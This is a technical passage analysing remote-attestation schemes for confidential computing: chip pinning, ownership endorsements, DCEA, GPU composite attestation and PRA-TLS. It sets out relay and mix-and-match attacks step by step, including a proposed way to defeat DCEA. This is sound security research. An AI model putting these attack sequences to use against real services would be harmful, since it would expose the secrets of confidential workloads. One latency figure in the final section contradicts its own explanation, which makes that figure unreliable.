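4. **Comparison.** V validates the organisation's certificate and compares the identifier in it with the one in the evidence. V can also consult the organisation's list of revoked certificates.

Certifying the attestation key instead would require a new certificate after every firmware update, because the key changes each time.

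Sakurai ran each operation at least 200 times. On TDX, the comparison added 5.2 milliseconds to a local check that took about 14 milliseconds. On SGX it added 5.5 milliseconds, but this was only 4.5 per cent of the ordinary check, which took longer because it included a request to a Microsoft server. Consulting the revocation list added less than a millisecond. Sakurai used an emulator for Arm CCA because no production hardware was available.

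#### The Proof of Cloud Alliance

The Proof of Cloud Alliance is a group of companies and blockchain projects that maintains a shared registry of chip identifiers and the facilities that house the machines. According to zkVerify (2025), a member of the alliance, several members check and sign every entry. Sakurai reports that additions require a majority vote, and that the evidence for an entry can include a visit by members or a tamper-evident radio tag.

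Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* documents the software that uses the registry. The server validates a quote, extracts the PPID or CHIP_ID and looks it up in the registry. If the machine is listed and not revoked, the server issues a signed token with the machine's identifier and measurements.

| | Platforms | Who vouches for the machine | How to withdraw one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
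| VLEK | SEV-SNP | AMD certifies the provider's key, and the provider requests it for its machines | Not through the certificate, which does not identify the machine |
| POE | SGX, TDX | The owner, or another signer V trusts | Wait for expiry, reset the PIID or revoke the signer's certificate |
| TEE Anchor | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP, Arm CCA | The organisation that manages it | Add its certificate to the organisation's revocation list |
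| Proof of Cloud | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Members of the alliance | Add its identifier to the shared revocation list |

Google publishes its own registry, which covers only TDX servers in its cloud. According to Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance*, V looks up the PPID from the quote and receives a record with the server's zone and the date Google last provisioned the server's attestation certificates. Flashbots has added the lookup to its verification software, but it would prefer POE because any hosting company could use that.

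### The same attack on a PC and on a remote service

Suppose V has pinned the right chip in each of three cases. In the first, Alice wants to check her own PC, A, which now contains malware, and M is the attacker's machine. In the other two, V wants to send a secret to a remote service. The attacker controls A, which is unlisted, and M is an honest, listed server that runs the approved software.

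| Step | Alice's PC, with pinning | Remote service, with pinning | Remote service, with pinning and session binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Connection | V connects to A, in front of Alice | V connects to A, believing it is the service | V connects to A, believing it is the service |
| 2. Challenge | Malware on A forwards the nonce n to M | A forwards n to M | A forwards n to M |
| 3. Evidence | M's TPM signs n and its clean measurements | M returns a report with n and its identifier | M returns a report with its identifier and a hash of n and its own public key |
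| 4. Identity check | M's key is not the pinned one, so V rejects the evidence | M is on the list, so the check succeeds | M is on the list, so the check succeeds |
| 5. Session check | Not needed | None | The hash does not match the key on V's connection, so V rejects the evidence |
| 6. Result | The attack fails | V sends its secret to A | A gets nothing it can read |

On the PC, the malware could use A's own TPM instead. The key would then be correct, but the measurements would include the malware. Alice knows which machine she is about to use, and the pinned key belongs to the chip inside it, so the measurements describe that machine.

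Accepting only known machines fails if a thief replaces the whole PC, as in the kiosk scenario of *Catching the Cuckoo*, because the replacement can forward the verifier's challenges to the stolen machine.

In the remote service case, V knows that M is a good machine but not that V's connection ends at M. Shortening the list of known machines does not help, because even if M is the only entry, A can forward the challenge to it.

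If the list covers a public cloud, the attacker can rent a confidential VM there and load the approved software, so he may not have to find a listed server that answers strangers. His VM's quote will contain a PPID from Google's registry like any other customer's.

Google also writes a hash of the VM's project number, zone and instance number into a field of the quote called MR_OWNER. If V knows which instance to expect, it can reject a quote from the attacker's rented VM. As Google says, this protects against quotes from other VMs and projects. But the attacker can still forward the challenge to the expected instance if that instance answers him, so this check does not replace session binding.

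Proof of Cloud tokens have the same limitation. According to the project's documentation, the caller controls the report data, and whoever relies on the token must compare this field with their own challenge. A nonce in that field would match in the middle column of the trace too, so the field also has to contain a value tied to V's connection.

### Does TEE Anchor stop relays?

Sakurai writes that a report relayed from a different machine does not pass, because the organisation's certificate is bound to the chip. This is true of a relay as *TEE Anchor* defines it, where the attacker runs a TEE on his own machine and presents its genuine report with a certificate for one of the organisation's machines. The identifiers in the report and the certificate differ, so V rejects them.

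In the middle column of the trace, however, the attacker forwards the challenge to one of the organisation's machines. The report and the certificate then contain the same identifier, so the comparison succeeds. The comparison uses no information about V's connection.

Sakurai's separate argument about attested TLS does cover this kind of relay, but it assumes a protocol that already uses session binding. The relay then requires a leaked key, and TEE Anchor makes that leak less likely by requiring a machine in a guarded building. TEE Anchor alone would let the relay through, so the claim holds only for session binding and TEE Anchor together, provided that nothing except a physical attack can leak the key.

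Pinning reduces the harm from a diversion attack, which session binding cannot detect. The attacker can still steer V to a different server, but only to one on V's list. If V must use one particular server, it can list only that server.

### Who supplies the list, and on what proof?

A list of known machines is reliable only if the person who adds each machine can tell which chip is in it, which is the original problem. Suppose an administrator registers a server that already contains malware. The malware can forward the administrator's request to the attacker's machine and return that machine's certificate. The administrator then adds the attacker's chip to the list.

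For Intel machines, TEE Anchor's registration step checks only the manufacturer's certificate, not the quote. Sakurai justifies this by assuming that the administrator obtains the quote legitimately in a secure environment. Checking the quote would not expose the malware, because M can supply a valid one. An organisation could reduce the risk by registering each server before it connects to a network. The processor inventory that Intel recommends for POE also helps, because it would not include a chip the provider never bought.

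A more basic objection is that the list moves trust from the chip to the data-centre operator, when confidential computing was supposed to make trusting the operator unnecessary. A dishonest operator can certify a server and then attach an interposer to it. Flashbots replies that customers already depend on the operator's physical security, because chip makers exclude physical attacks from their threat models. With an endorsement, customers at least know which company they depend on.

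A reader raised a similar objection to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, asking whether its conclusion was simply to trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The author, a developer at Ritual, replied that the attacks require possession of the server, and that an endorsement from a large provider addresses that risk. He conceded that a government could still compel a provider to cooperate and that the approach concentrates TEE services among a few companies.

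According to the same essay, every network that published a response to WireTap and TEE.fail either already restricted which operators could join or began to do so. POE could open such networks to smaller hosting companies, because these companies can sign endorsements on the same terms as Google. Each network would still have to decide which companies' endorsements to trust.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance tries to avoid dependence on a single operator. At its first level of verification, human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. According to the essay, this is the only level in operation, and inspecting every processor individually probably cannot work on a large scale. The second level would use Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol by Rezabek and colleagues that ties a confidential VM to a TPM on its host. Only the third level would monitor machines continuously.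 Until it is running, an entry shows only where a machine was on the day witnesses checked it.

### Machines that are sold, stolen or moved

A chip keeps its identifier when its server leaves the building. If a provider sells a listed server, the buyer can open it at home and still pass the identity check until the verifier learns of the sale.

Revocation is a particular weakness of POE. The draft has no way to revoke an individual endorsement within the protocol, and Intel's software makes each one valid for five years by default. If a thief takes a server one year after its owner endorsed it, the endorsement could remain valid for another four. Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter lifetimes and suggest renewing endorsements when Intel updates its security requirements. An owner can also use a separate signing certificate for each group of servers. Revoking that certificate invalidates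 the endorsements for the whole group.

Their other remedy is a factory reset when ownership changes. The reset gives the server a new PIID, so the old endorsements no longer match. This works for an honest sale, but a thief has no reason to reset the server. Flashbots adds that a dishonest data-centre operator could hand endorsed machines to an accomplice without resetting them.

With TEE Anchor, the organisation can revoke a machine's certificate without waiting for the chip's manufacturer. V benefits only if it fetches the revocation list, and the design makes fetching it optional. Proof of Cloud's server always checks its revocation list and gives it priority over the list of approved machines. But the developers build the revocation list into the server's software, so a running server does not apply a new entry until its operator installs a newer version.

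Short lifetimes and prompt revocation limit the damage, but the owner first has to notice that a machine is missing. If someone took a server out of the building for a weekend and returned it with an interposer installed, it would remain on every list.

### The loss of anonymity

Pinning requires a stable identifier, which also lets verifiers recognise the machine each time it attests. Bronk and colleagues warn that anyone who receives a PIID can use it to track a server, and that an endorsement also reveals the owner. A cloud provider may not mind, since it wants customers to know the server is its own. But if a person's laptop sent the same identifier to her bank, her employer and a news site, they could combine their records about her.

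TPMs can avoid this with Direct Anonymous Attestation (DAA), which Brickell, Camenisch and Chen introduced in 2004. DAA lets a TPM prove that it is genuine without revealing which TPM it is.

1. **Joining.** The TPM generates a secret number f and uses its endorsement key to prove to an issuer that it is genuine. The issuer signs f without seeing it. This signature is the TPM's credential.
2. **Signing.** To attest, the TPM and its computer produce a *zero-knowledge proof* that they hold a credential from the issuer. Such a proof convinces V that the statement is true but reveals nothing else. It also covers the message that the TPM wants to sign.
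3. **Verification.** V checks the proof with the issuer's public key. V learns that one of the issuer's TPMs signed the message but not which one, and cannot tell whether two such signatures came from the same TPM.

With the ordinary method, a certificate authority sees the endorsement key whenever a TPM requests a certificate for a new attestation key, so the authority could help a verifier identify the user. A DAA issuer takes part only when the TPM joins, and even an issuer that cooperates with the verifier should not be able to link a later signature to the TPM.

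This anonymity enables a cuckoo attack. If malware on A forwards V's challenge to M, M's proof is as valid as one from A's TPM, and V has no identifier to tell them apart.

DAA can also give up some of the anonymity. V chooses a name, such as its web address, and the TPM converts this into a number ζ and calculates

N = ζ^f

The proof also shows that N contains the same f as the credential. A TPM always produces the same N for the same name, so N serves as a pseudonym. A website that uses a different name receives a different pseudonym, and the two sites cannot tell that the pseudonyms belong to the same TPM.

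The pseudonym also lets V exclude a broken TPM once its secret f has become public. V calculates ζ^f for each published secret and rejects any proof whose N matches one of the results. This does not help while the attacker keeps the extracted secret private.

Alice's bank could pin the pseudonym of her PC's TPM without learning an identifier that other websites also see. If malware later forwarded the bank's challenge to M, M's TPM would produce a different pseudonym, which the bank would reject. But the bank must record the pseudonym while the TPM in Alice's PC is answering. If the malware is already present when Alice registers her PC, it can forward that first challenge too, and the bank will pin the pseudonym of M's TPM.

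## What if the evidence comes from several components?

If the evidence comes from several components, V also has to establish that they are in the same machine, which valid signatures do not show. For example, an AI service might send V separate signed statements from its processor, GPU and TPM. An attacker can collect these statements from different machines and present them together.

Requiring the same nonce in all three statements does not prevent this. It shows that each component produced its statement after V sent the nonce, but A can forward the nonce to a GPU in one building and a TPM in another. The attacker also no longer needs a single machine that passes every check. For example, he could take the TPM quote from a rented cloud server and the processor's evidence from a server he has opened at home.

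To tie two components together, one of them has to sign or encrypt a value that depends on the other. For instance, the processor's evidence could include a hash of the TPM's public key. V then has to consider who supplied that key.

### How an NVIDIA GPU attests

A confidential VM protects data in the processor and its memory, but large AI models run on GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode extends the protection to the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), this mode encrypts the PCIe link between the processor and the GPU. On servers with several GPUs, it also encrypts NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between them. The aim is to protect model weights, prompts and generated text throughout the system.

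*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a GPU proves that it is genuine:

1. **Identity.** NVIDIA builds a unique identity key into each GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. **Attestation key.** The GPU combines a built-in secret with measurements of its firmware to derive its attestation key.
3. **Certificates.** The verifier follows a chain of five certificates to NVIDIA's root and asks an NVIDIA server whether any of them has lost its validity. Two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from its driver.
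4. **Report.** The verifier retrieves a signed report with the GPU's measurements and details of its firmware and driver.
5. **Release.** If every check succeeds, the user can switch the GPU to its READY state.

The VM and the GPU also exchange keys to set up an encrypted channel. This works much like session binding inside the server. Suppose a malicious hypervisor connects an honest VM to a GPU in another computer. If the VM checks the same GPU that it exchanges keys with, the hypervisor can forward the traffic but can't read it.

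V takes no part in that key exchange. It receives the GPU's report, which describes the GPU but not the VM at the other end of the channel. V therefore depends on the VM's software to use the GPU described in the report, and on the processor's evidence to show that this software is trustworthy.

### A borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues exploited this dependence in TEE.fail. A key they had extracted from an Intel server let them sign TDX quotes for a computer without TEE protection. They then presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own.

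They targeted dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running software containers in TDX, and attacked two applications that rely on it. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, interactive documents containing code, and the other gives users access to a language model. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while the workloads ran without TEE protection.

| Evidence | Origin | What V would conclude | What was true |
|---|---|---|---|
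| TDX quote | Signed with the help of the extracted Intel key | Approved software is running in a confidential VM | The software had no TEE protection |
| GPU report | A genuine GPU in another computer | The VM uses a GPU in confidential mode | The workload did not use that GPU's protection |

The attack required an extracted Intel key and a genuine GPU to answer the challenge. The researchers did not need to extract a key from the GPU or falsify its report. An operator who did the same could read every prompt users sent to the model.

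With a genuine TDX quote, V could have relied on approved software in the VM to check the VM's own GPU. Because the quote was forged, it was no evidence that such software was running. A list of trusted processors would stop this attack if the stolen key came from a processor not on the list.

### What composite verification binds

Several companies now offer to check a processor and a GPU together. Intel Trust Authority, Intel's online verification service, calls this composite attestation. Intel (2026) describes the procedure in documentation from June:

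1. Client software collects a TDX quote from the VM and, separately, a report from the GPU's driver.
2. Intel's service verifies the quote and forwards the GPU report to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service.
3. NVIDIA's service compares the report with reference values and returns a signed result.
4. Intel's service combines both results in one signed token.

The token shows that two independent verifiers each accepted their part of the evidence. However, the sample token in the documentation contains no statement that the processor and the GPU are in the same machine. The documentation allows the GPU to be "local or remote", as long as the GPU and its driver are on the same server.

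A single request can cover up to eight GPUs. The token contains a result for each GPU and an overall result. A positive overall result means that every GPU passed, but each could still be in a different server.

V could link the components itself. The sample token includes an identifier for the Intel platform and another for each GPU. If the organisation that runs the servers published which identifiers belong together, V could reject any other combination.

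Alternatively, the approved software in the VM could check its GPU and put a hash of the GPU's report into the TDX report data, so that the TDX signature covers both reports. This would not have stopped Chuang and colleagues, because someone who can forge TDX quotes can include the hash of a borrowed report.

#### Azure's draft profile

*EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) defines a common format for such results on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Its six authors work for Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA. They want the format to do more than Intel's token, so that a server releases a secret only when all components are "cryptographically bound and jointly trusted".

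The format has an optional field, *ear_all_submods_bound*, that records whether the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". The draft does not explain how a verifier should determine this, so two verifiers could both write "true" after quite different checks. V therefore has to know what its verifier did before relying on the field.

The draft also assumes that the hardware stays the same after deployment. A result describes the system only at the time the verifier collected the evidence, so the provider has to prevent anyone from connecting a new GPU to a running VM. The draft further assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over direct connections such as NVLink, which is a considerable restriction for models too large for one GPU.

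The version of May 21, 2026 is an individual submission to the IETF, with an expiry date of November 22.

#### NVIDIA's part of the result

In the draft, the section from NVIDIA's verifier includes the GPU's model, its attestation key and the nonce. It has no field for the VM or processor that uses the GPU.

It does have a field for the purpose of the check. A GPU can also answer requests that do not come through a VM, for example when a data centre inspects its equipment. This field lets V reject a result from such an inspection when it expects one for a confidential VM. But if A borrows a report from a GPU that serves someone else's confidential VM, the purpose will still be correct.

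NVIDIA's verifier establishes that a GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware. Evidence linking the GPU to a particular VM still has to come from the software in that VM, or from somebody who knows which GPU is in which server.

### Using a TPM to prove location

V can also combine evidence from several components to learn where a server is, which TDX evidence alone does not reveal. *Data Center Execution Assurance* (DCEA), the protocol by Rezabek and colleagues, adds evidence from a TPM that a cloud provider has certified. V then relies on the chip maker to vouch for the processor and on the cloud provider to vouch for its location.

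Suppose an operator runs an AI service and tells V that the service is in a well-known provider's data centre. DCEA has one version for confidential VMs that the provider manages and another for bare-metal servers, where the operator rents the whole machine and installs the hypervisor.

#### In a managed VM

Cloud providers usually give each VM a *virtual TPM* (vTPM), a program that imitates a TPM. The vTPM and the TDX registers both record what the VM loads at startup, so their measurements should match.

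| Measured software | vTPM registers | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP | Arm CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual firmware | 0 | MRTD | Launch digest | Initial measurement |
| Firmware data and settings | 1 and 7 | Runtime register 0 | None | Runtime register 0 |
| Kernel, initial ramdisk and boot settings | 2 to 5 | Runtime register 1 | None | Runtime register 1 |
| Applications | 8 to 15 | Runtime register 2 | None | Runtime register 2 |

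The values can differ because one TDX register can correspond to several vTPM registers. Software in the VM can use the vTPM's event log to recalculate them in the form TDX uses.

V asks the VM for a TDX quote and a vTPM quote, and either V or the VM compares them. If the VM compares them, it can send V only the result and keep the vTPM's certificates private. Some operators care about this because the certificates often reveal the cloud region and zone.

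The comparison detects a vTPM quote from another machine only if that machine runs different software, because identical software produces identical values, as Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge. An operator could run the VM on a server at home and rent a second VM with the same software in the cloud. The cloud VM's vTPM quote would match the measurements of the VM at home.

Rezabek and colleagues consider relays irrelevant in this version because they assume that the provider runs the vTPM and the software beneath the VM. But V does not know that yet, since it is still trying to find out whether the VM is on the provider's server.

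#### On a bare-metal server

On a bare-metal server, the operator controls the hypervisor and could modify it, so the protocol also has to verify the software beneath the VM. It uses the server's physical TPM and Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), a processor feature that measures the hypervisor as it starts.

1. **Measured start.** TXT records the hypervisor and the vTPM program in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
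2. **Sealed key.** The vTPM creates an attestation key that it can use only while these registers contain the approved values.
3. **Endorsement.** The physical TPM, which the cloud provider has certified, signs a hash of the vTPM's public key.
4. **Link to the VM.** The confidential VM puts a hash of the vTPM's public key and V's nonce into its TDX report data.
5. **Verification.** V checks both quotes, the nonce, the hash and the certificates. It also compares the vTPM and TDX measurements and checks registers 17 and 18.

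If the operator starts a modified hypervisor, registers 17 and 18 change and the vTPM can no longer use its key. If he replaces the key with one of his own, the provider-certified TPM will not have signed the new key.

#### The mix-and-match attack

DCEA mainly addresses what Rezabek and colleagues call a *mix-and-match* attack. The operator runs the confidential VM on his own server, A, but forwards its TPM requests to a server in the data centre, M. The quotes from A and M are both genuine and contain V's nonce, so V concludes that the VM is in the data centre, while the operator can attach an interposer to A.

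Rezabek and colleagues argue that the hash in the TDX evidence exposes the attack. If the VM hashed the key of A's vTPM but the quote comes from M's vTPM, the hash does not match the key that signed the quote.

This is true only if the VM knows which key belongs to the vTPM on its own machine. In the detailed definition of the protocol, the VM asks the host for a TPM quote, and the host returns the quote together with the public key. The VM then hashes whatever key it received. On A, the operator controls the host, which seems to leave room for the following attack:

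1. V sends its nonce n to A.
2. A forwards n to a confidential VM on M, which runs the same approved software. That VM returns a TDX quote, a vTPM quote and the vTPM's public key, pk_T.
3. A discards M's TDX quote and gives the vTPM quote and pk_T to the VM on A.
4. The VM on A puts H(pk_T ‖ n) into its report data, and A's processor supplies a genuine TDX quote.
5. V finds that the hash matches, the measurements agree and the provider has certified the TPM.

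Sealing the key does not prevent this, because the key stays on M, which is in the approved state. The attacker only needs M to sign a nonce, which M does for any verifier.

V could detect the attack if it knew which processor belongs with which TPM. Rezabek and colleagues mention that TDX evidence contains a unique hardware identifier, but their verification steps do not compare it with the TPM's certificate. If a provider certified the two identifiers together, V would see that A's processor does not belong with M's TPM.

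With such certificates, however, V could already tell from the processor's identifier whose server it was. The TPM would mainly add evidence of which hypervisor the server runs. Rezabek and colleagues make a similar distinction when they compare DCEA with Intel's ownership endorsements. An endorsement identifies the hardware's owner, but a malicious owner could still run a modified hypervisor that spies on the VM through side channels.

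#### What the proof assumes

Rezabek and colleagues also give a formal proof in the *universal composability* framework, which involves defining an ideal system that is secure by definition and showing that nobody can distinguish the real protocol from it. Here the ideal system is a TEE that can truthfully attest to being in the cloud. In the proof, the attacker controls the host's software.

The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware, that the TPM is genuine and correctly certified, and that the processor isolates VMs as specified. It excludes hardware flaws unknown at deployment. It also relies on AGATE, an existing framework for modelling TEEs, and one step uses a conjecture from AGATE. The paper calls its argument a proof sketch, which gives less assurance than a complete proof.

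The most important step in the proof is the claim that a relay attacker cannot get a valid vTPM quote from another machine, because the sealed key does not work there. This holds for a machine without the key or with the wrong software, but not for M, which has its own sealed key and the approved software. The proof therefore seems to need the further assumption that no approved machine answers a challenge on behalf of another.

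#### Trusting the cloud provider

A TPM cannot measure which building it is in. V learns the location only because the cloud provider has certified the TPM, and V has to trust the provider to certify only TPMs in its own data centres. The provider must also keep attackers away from the hardware and delete sensitive keys when a server leaves the building.

Rezabek and colleagues justify this trust by arguing that a provider that attacked its own customers' servers would lose more in reputation and future revenue than it could gain. This argument is plausible for the company as a whole, but less so for a technician who could sell one customer's secrets. The protocol depends on the provider's physical security to stop that technician.

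Trust in the provider's software is more limited. On a bare-metal server, V can check the hypervisor's measurements. In a managed VM, the provider runs the vTPM and issues its certificate, so V depends on the provider for both. If the link to the TPM fails, V still has TDX's ordinary protection but no longer knows where the server is.

#### Why DCEA does not yet fit AMD

SEV-SNP measures a VM only at launch. Its evidence therefore overlaps with just one vTPM register, number 0, which covers the virtual firmware. Many VMs use the same firmware, so Rezabek and colleagues consider this register not specific enough for a strong link. They expect the protocol to work on AMD if SEV-SNP gains runtime registers.

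Arm CCA already has suitable registers, but the researchers knew of no commercially available CCA hardware. Even TDX users have few cloud providers to choose from. Of the five the researchers compared, only Google fully supported both versions.

Some clouds insert a *paravisor*, a layer of software between the VM's operating system and the hypervisor. The paravisor's vTPM measures different components from those in the VM's own evidence, so V has no measurements in common to compare.

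#### Measured delays

Rezabek and colleagues repeated each operation 500 times. They estimate a total of about 0.6 seconds, but this fits only the figures for a virtual TPM and Google's cloud.

| Operation | Virtual TPM and Google Cloud VM | Hardware TPM and local bare-metal server |
|---|---|---|
| TPM quote | 0.3 seconds | 0.55 seconds |
| TDX attestation | 0.05 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparison of measurements | 0.2 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
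| Sum | 0.55 seconds | 1.85 seconds |

The paper gives a single figure for the comparison, which appears in both columns. The TPM and TDX can work at the same time, which would reduce the bare-metal total to about 1.3 seconds. This delay is acceptable when a client connects once and stays connected, but inconvenient for a service that attests on every request. Rezabek and colleagues suggest reusing an earlier TPM quote if the client sends no challenge. This saves time, but the client can no longer tell whether the quote is fresh.

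### Giving an enclave its TPM's key in advance

An enclave that already knows its own machine's TPM does not have to accept a key from the host. *SGXIO* uses this method to protect the enclave that checks the hypervisor, so an attacker cannot divert the enclave's request to a different TPM.

1. **Provisioning.** When a company assembles or installs the computer, it gives the enclave the public attestation key of the computer's TPM.
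2. **Sealing.** The enclave seals this key to its processor, together with redundant data that lets it detect changes later.
3. **Checking.** After each start, the enclave recovers the key and uses it to verify the TPM's quote.

A quote from another TPM fails because the signature does not match the stored key. The attacker also cannot substitute a sealed key from another computer, because the enclave's processor cannot decrypt it.

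The method depends on the first step, giving the enclave the TPM's key, because an attacker who could provision the enclave would give it the key of his own TPM. *SGXIO* suggests building a list of approved installers into the enclave, so that it accepts a TPM key only from them. These installers still have to identify the right TPM.

*SGXIO* also describes an attack that stays within one computer. The attacker leaves the approved hypervisor in place but starts a second copy of the enclave under the untrusted operating system, then passes the genuine TPM quote to this copy. The quote comes from the right TPM, and SGX cannot distinguish the two copies because they have the same code and keys. The second copy approves a fake keyboard driver, which lets the attacker read the driver's output and supply false input.

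The hypervisor can prevent this by hiding the TPM and the genuine enclave from the operating system, so that a copy of the enclave started by the attacker can't access either. Knowing that two components are in the same computer is therefore not always enough, because one may be running in the wrong environment.

### A key that only the same machine can derive

*PRA-TLS* does not require the enclave to know a TPM key in advance. A trusted background program called the attester daemon measures the application that the enclave serves and obtains a TPM quote. The enclave can reach the daemon only through that application, so the daemon has to show that it is on the same machine as the enclave.

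The daemon therefore has an enclave of its own. SGX can derive a sealing key from the processor and the identity of the developer who signed an enclave. Two enclaves from the same developer derive the same key if and only if they are on the same machine.

1. **Challenge.** V sends a nonce to the application's enclave during the TLS handshake.
2. **Request.** The enclave passes the nonce through the application to the daemon.
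3. **Evidence.** The daemon measures the application's code and gets a TPM quote that covers this measurement, the nonce and the system software. Its enclave encrypts the nonce with the sealing key.
4. **Comparison.** The application's enclave checks the encrypted nonce with its own sealing key. If they match, it puts the evidence into its TLS certificate and sends it to V.
5. **Appraisal.** V verifies the TPM's signature and compares the measurements with its reference values.

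If the application forwards the whole request to M, the daemon's enclave on M encrypts the nonce with M's key. The comparison fails and the application's enclave sends no evidence.

#### Combining two answers

The encrypted nonce shows that a daemon on the same machine received the request. But in the protocol as the paper describes it, the encrypted value does not cover the TPM quote. A malicious application on A could therefore send the nonce to both daemons, then give the enclave the encrypted nonce from A's daemon and the TPM quote from M's. The comparison would succeed even though the quote describes the healthy application on M.

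V can still detect this if it knows which TPM belongs to A. *PRA-TLS* assumes V has stored the TPM's attestation key beforehand, and M's quote is signed with a different key. But if V manages many machines and accepts any of their keys, the quote passes. Including a hash of the quote in the encrypted value would prevent this.

The researchers tested the protocol with Tamarin, which searches for attacks much as ProVerif does. It found no replay, forgery or relay attack that violated their conditions. Their main condition for relays is that, whenever V accepts evidence, both enclaves have derived the same key for its nonce. In the combined attack, both enclaves have derived the same key on A, so this condition would not reveal the attack.

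#### Trust and delay

*PRA-TLS* requires trust in much more software than SGX normally does. SGX protects an enclave even from a malicious operating system kernel, but the daemon's measurements are reliable only if the Linux kernel is intact. The protocol uses the TPM to check the kernel at startup and assumes that nobody compromises the kernel afterwards or moves the TPM to another machine.

The median connection took 1,301 milliseconds with *PRA-TLS* and 2.758 milliseconds with ordinary TLS. About 173 milliseconds of the difference came from creating a new certificate for each connection, whereas the ordinary connection used an existing one. Most of the rest was presumably spent on the evidence, which includes both a TPM quote and an SGX quote.
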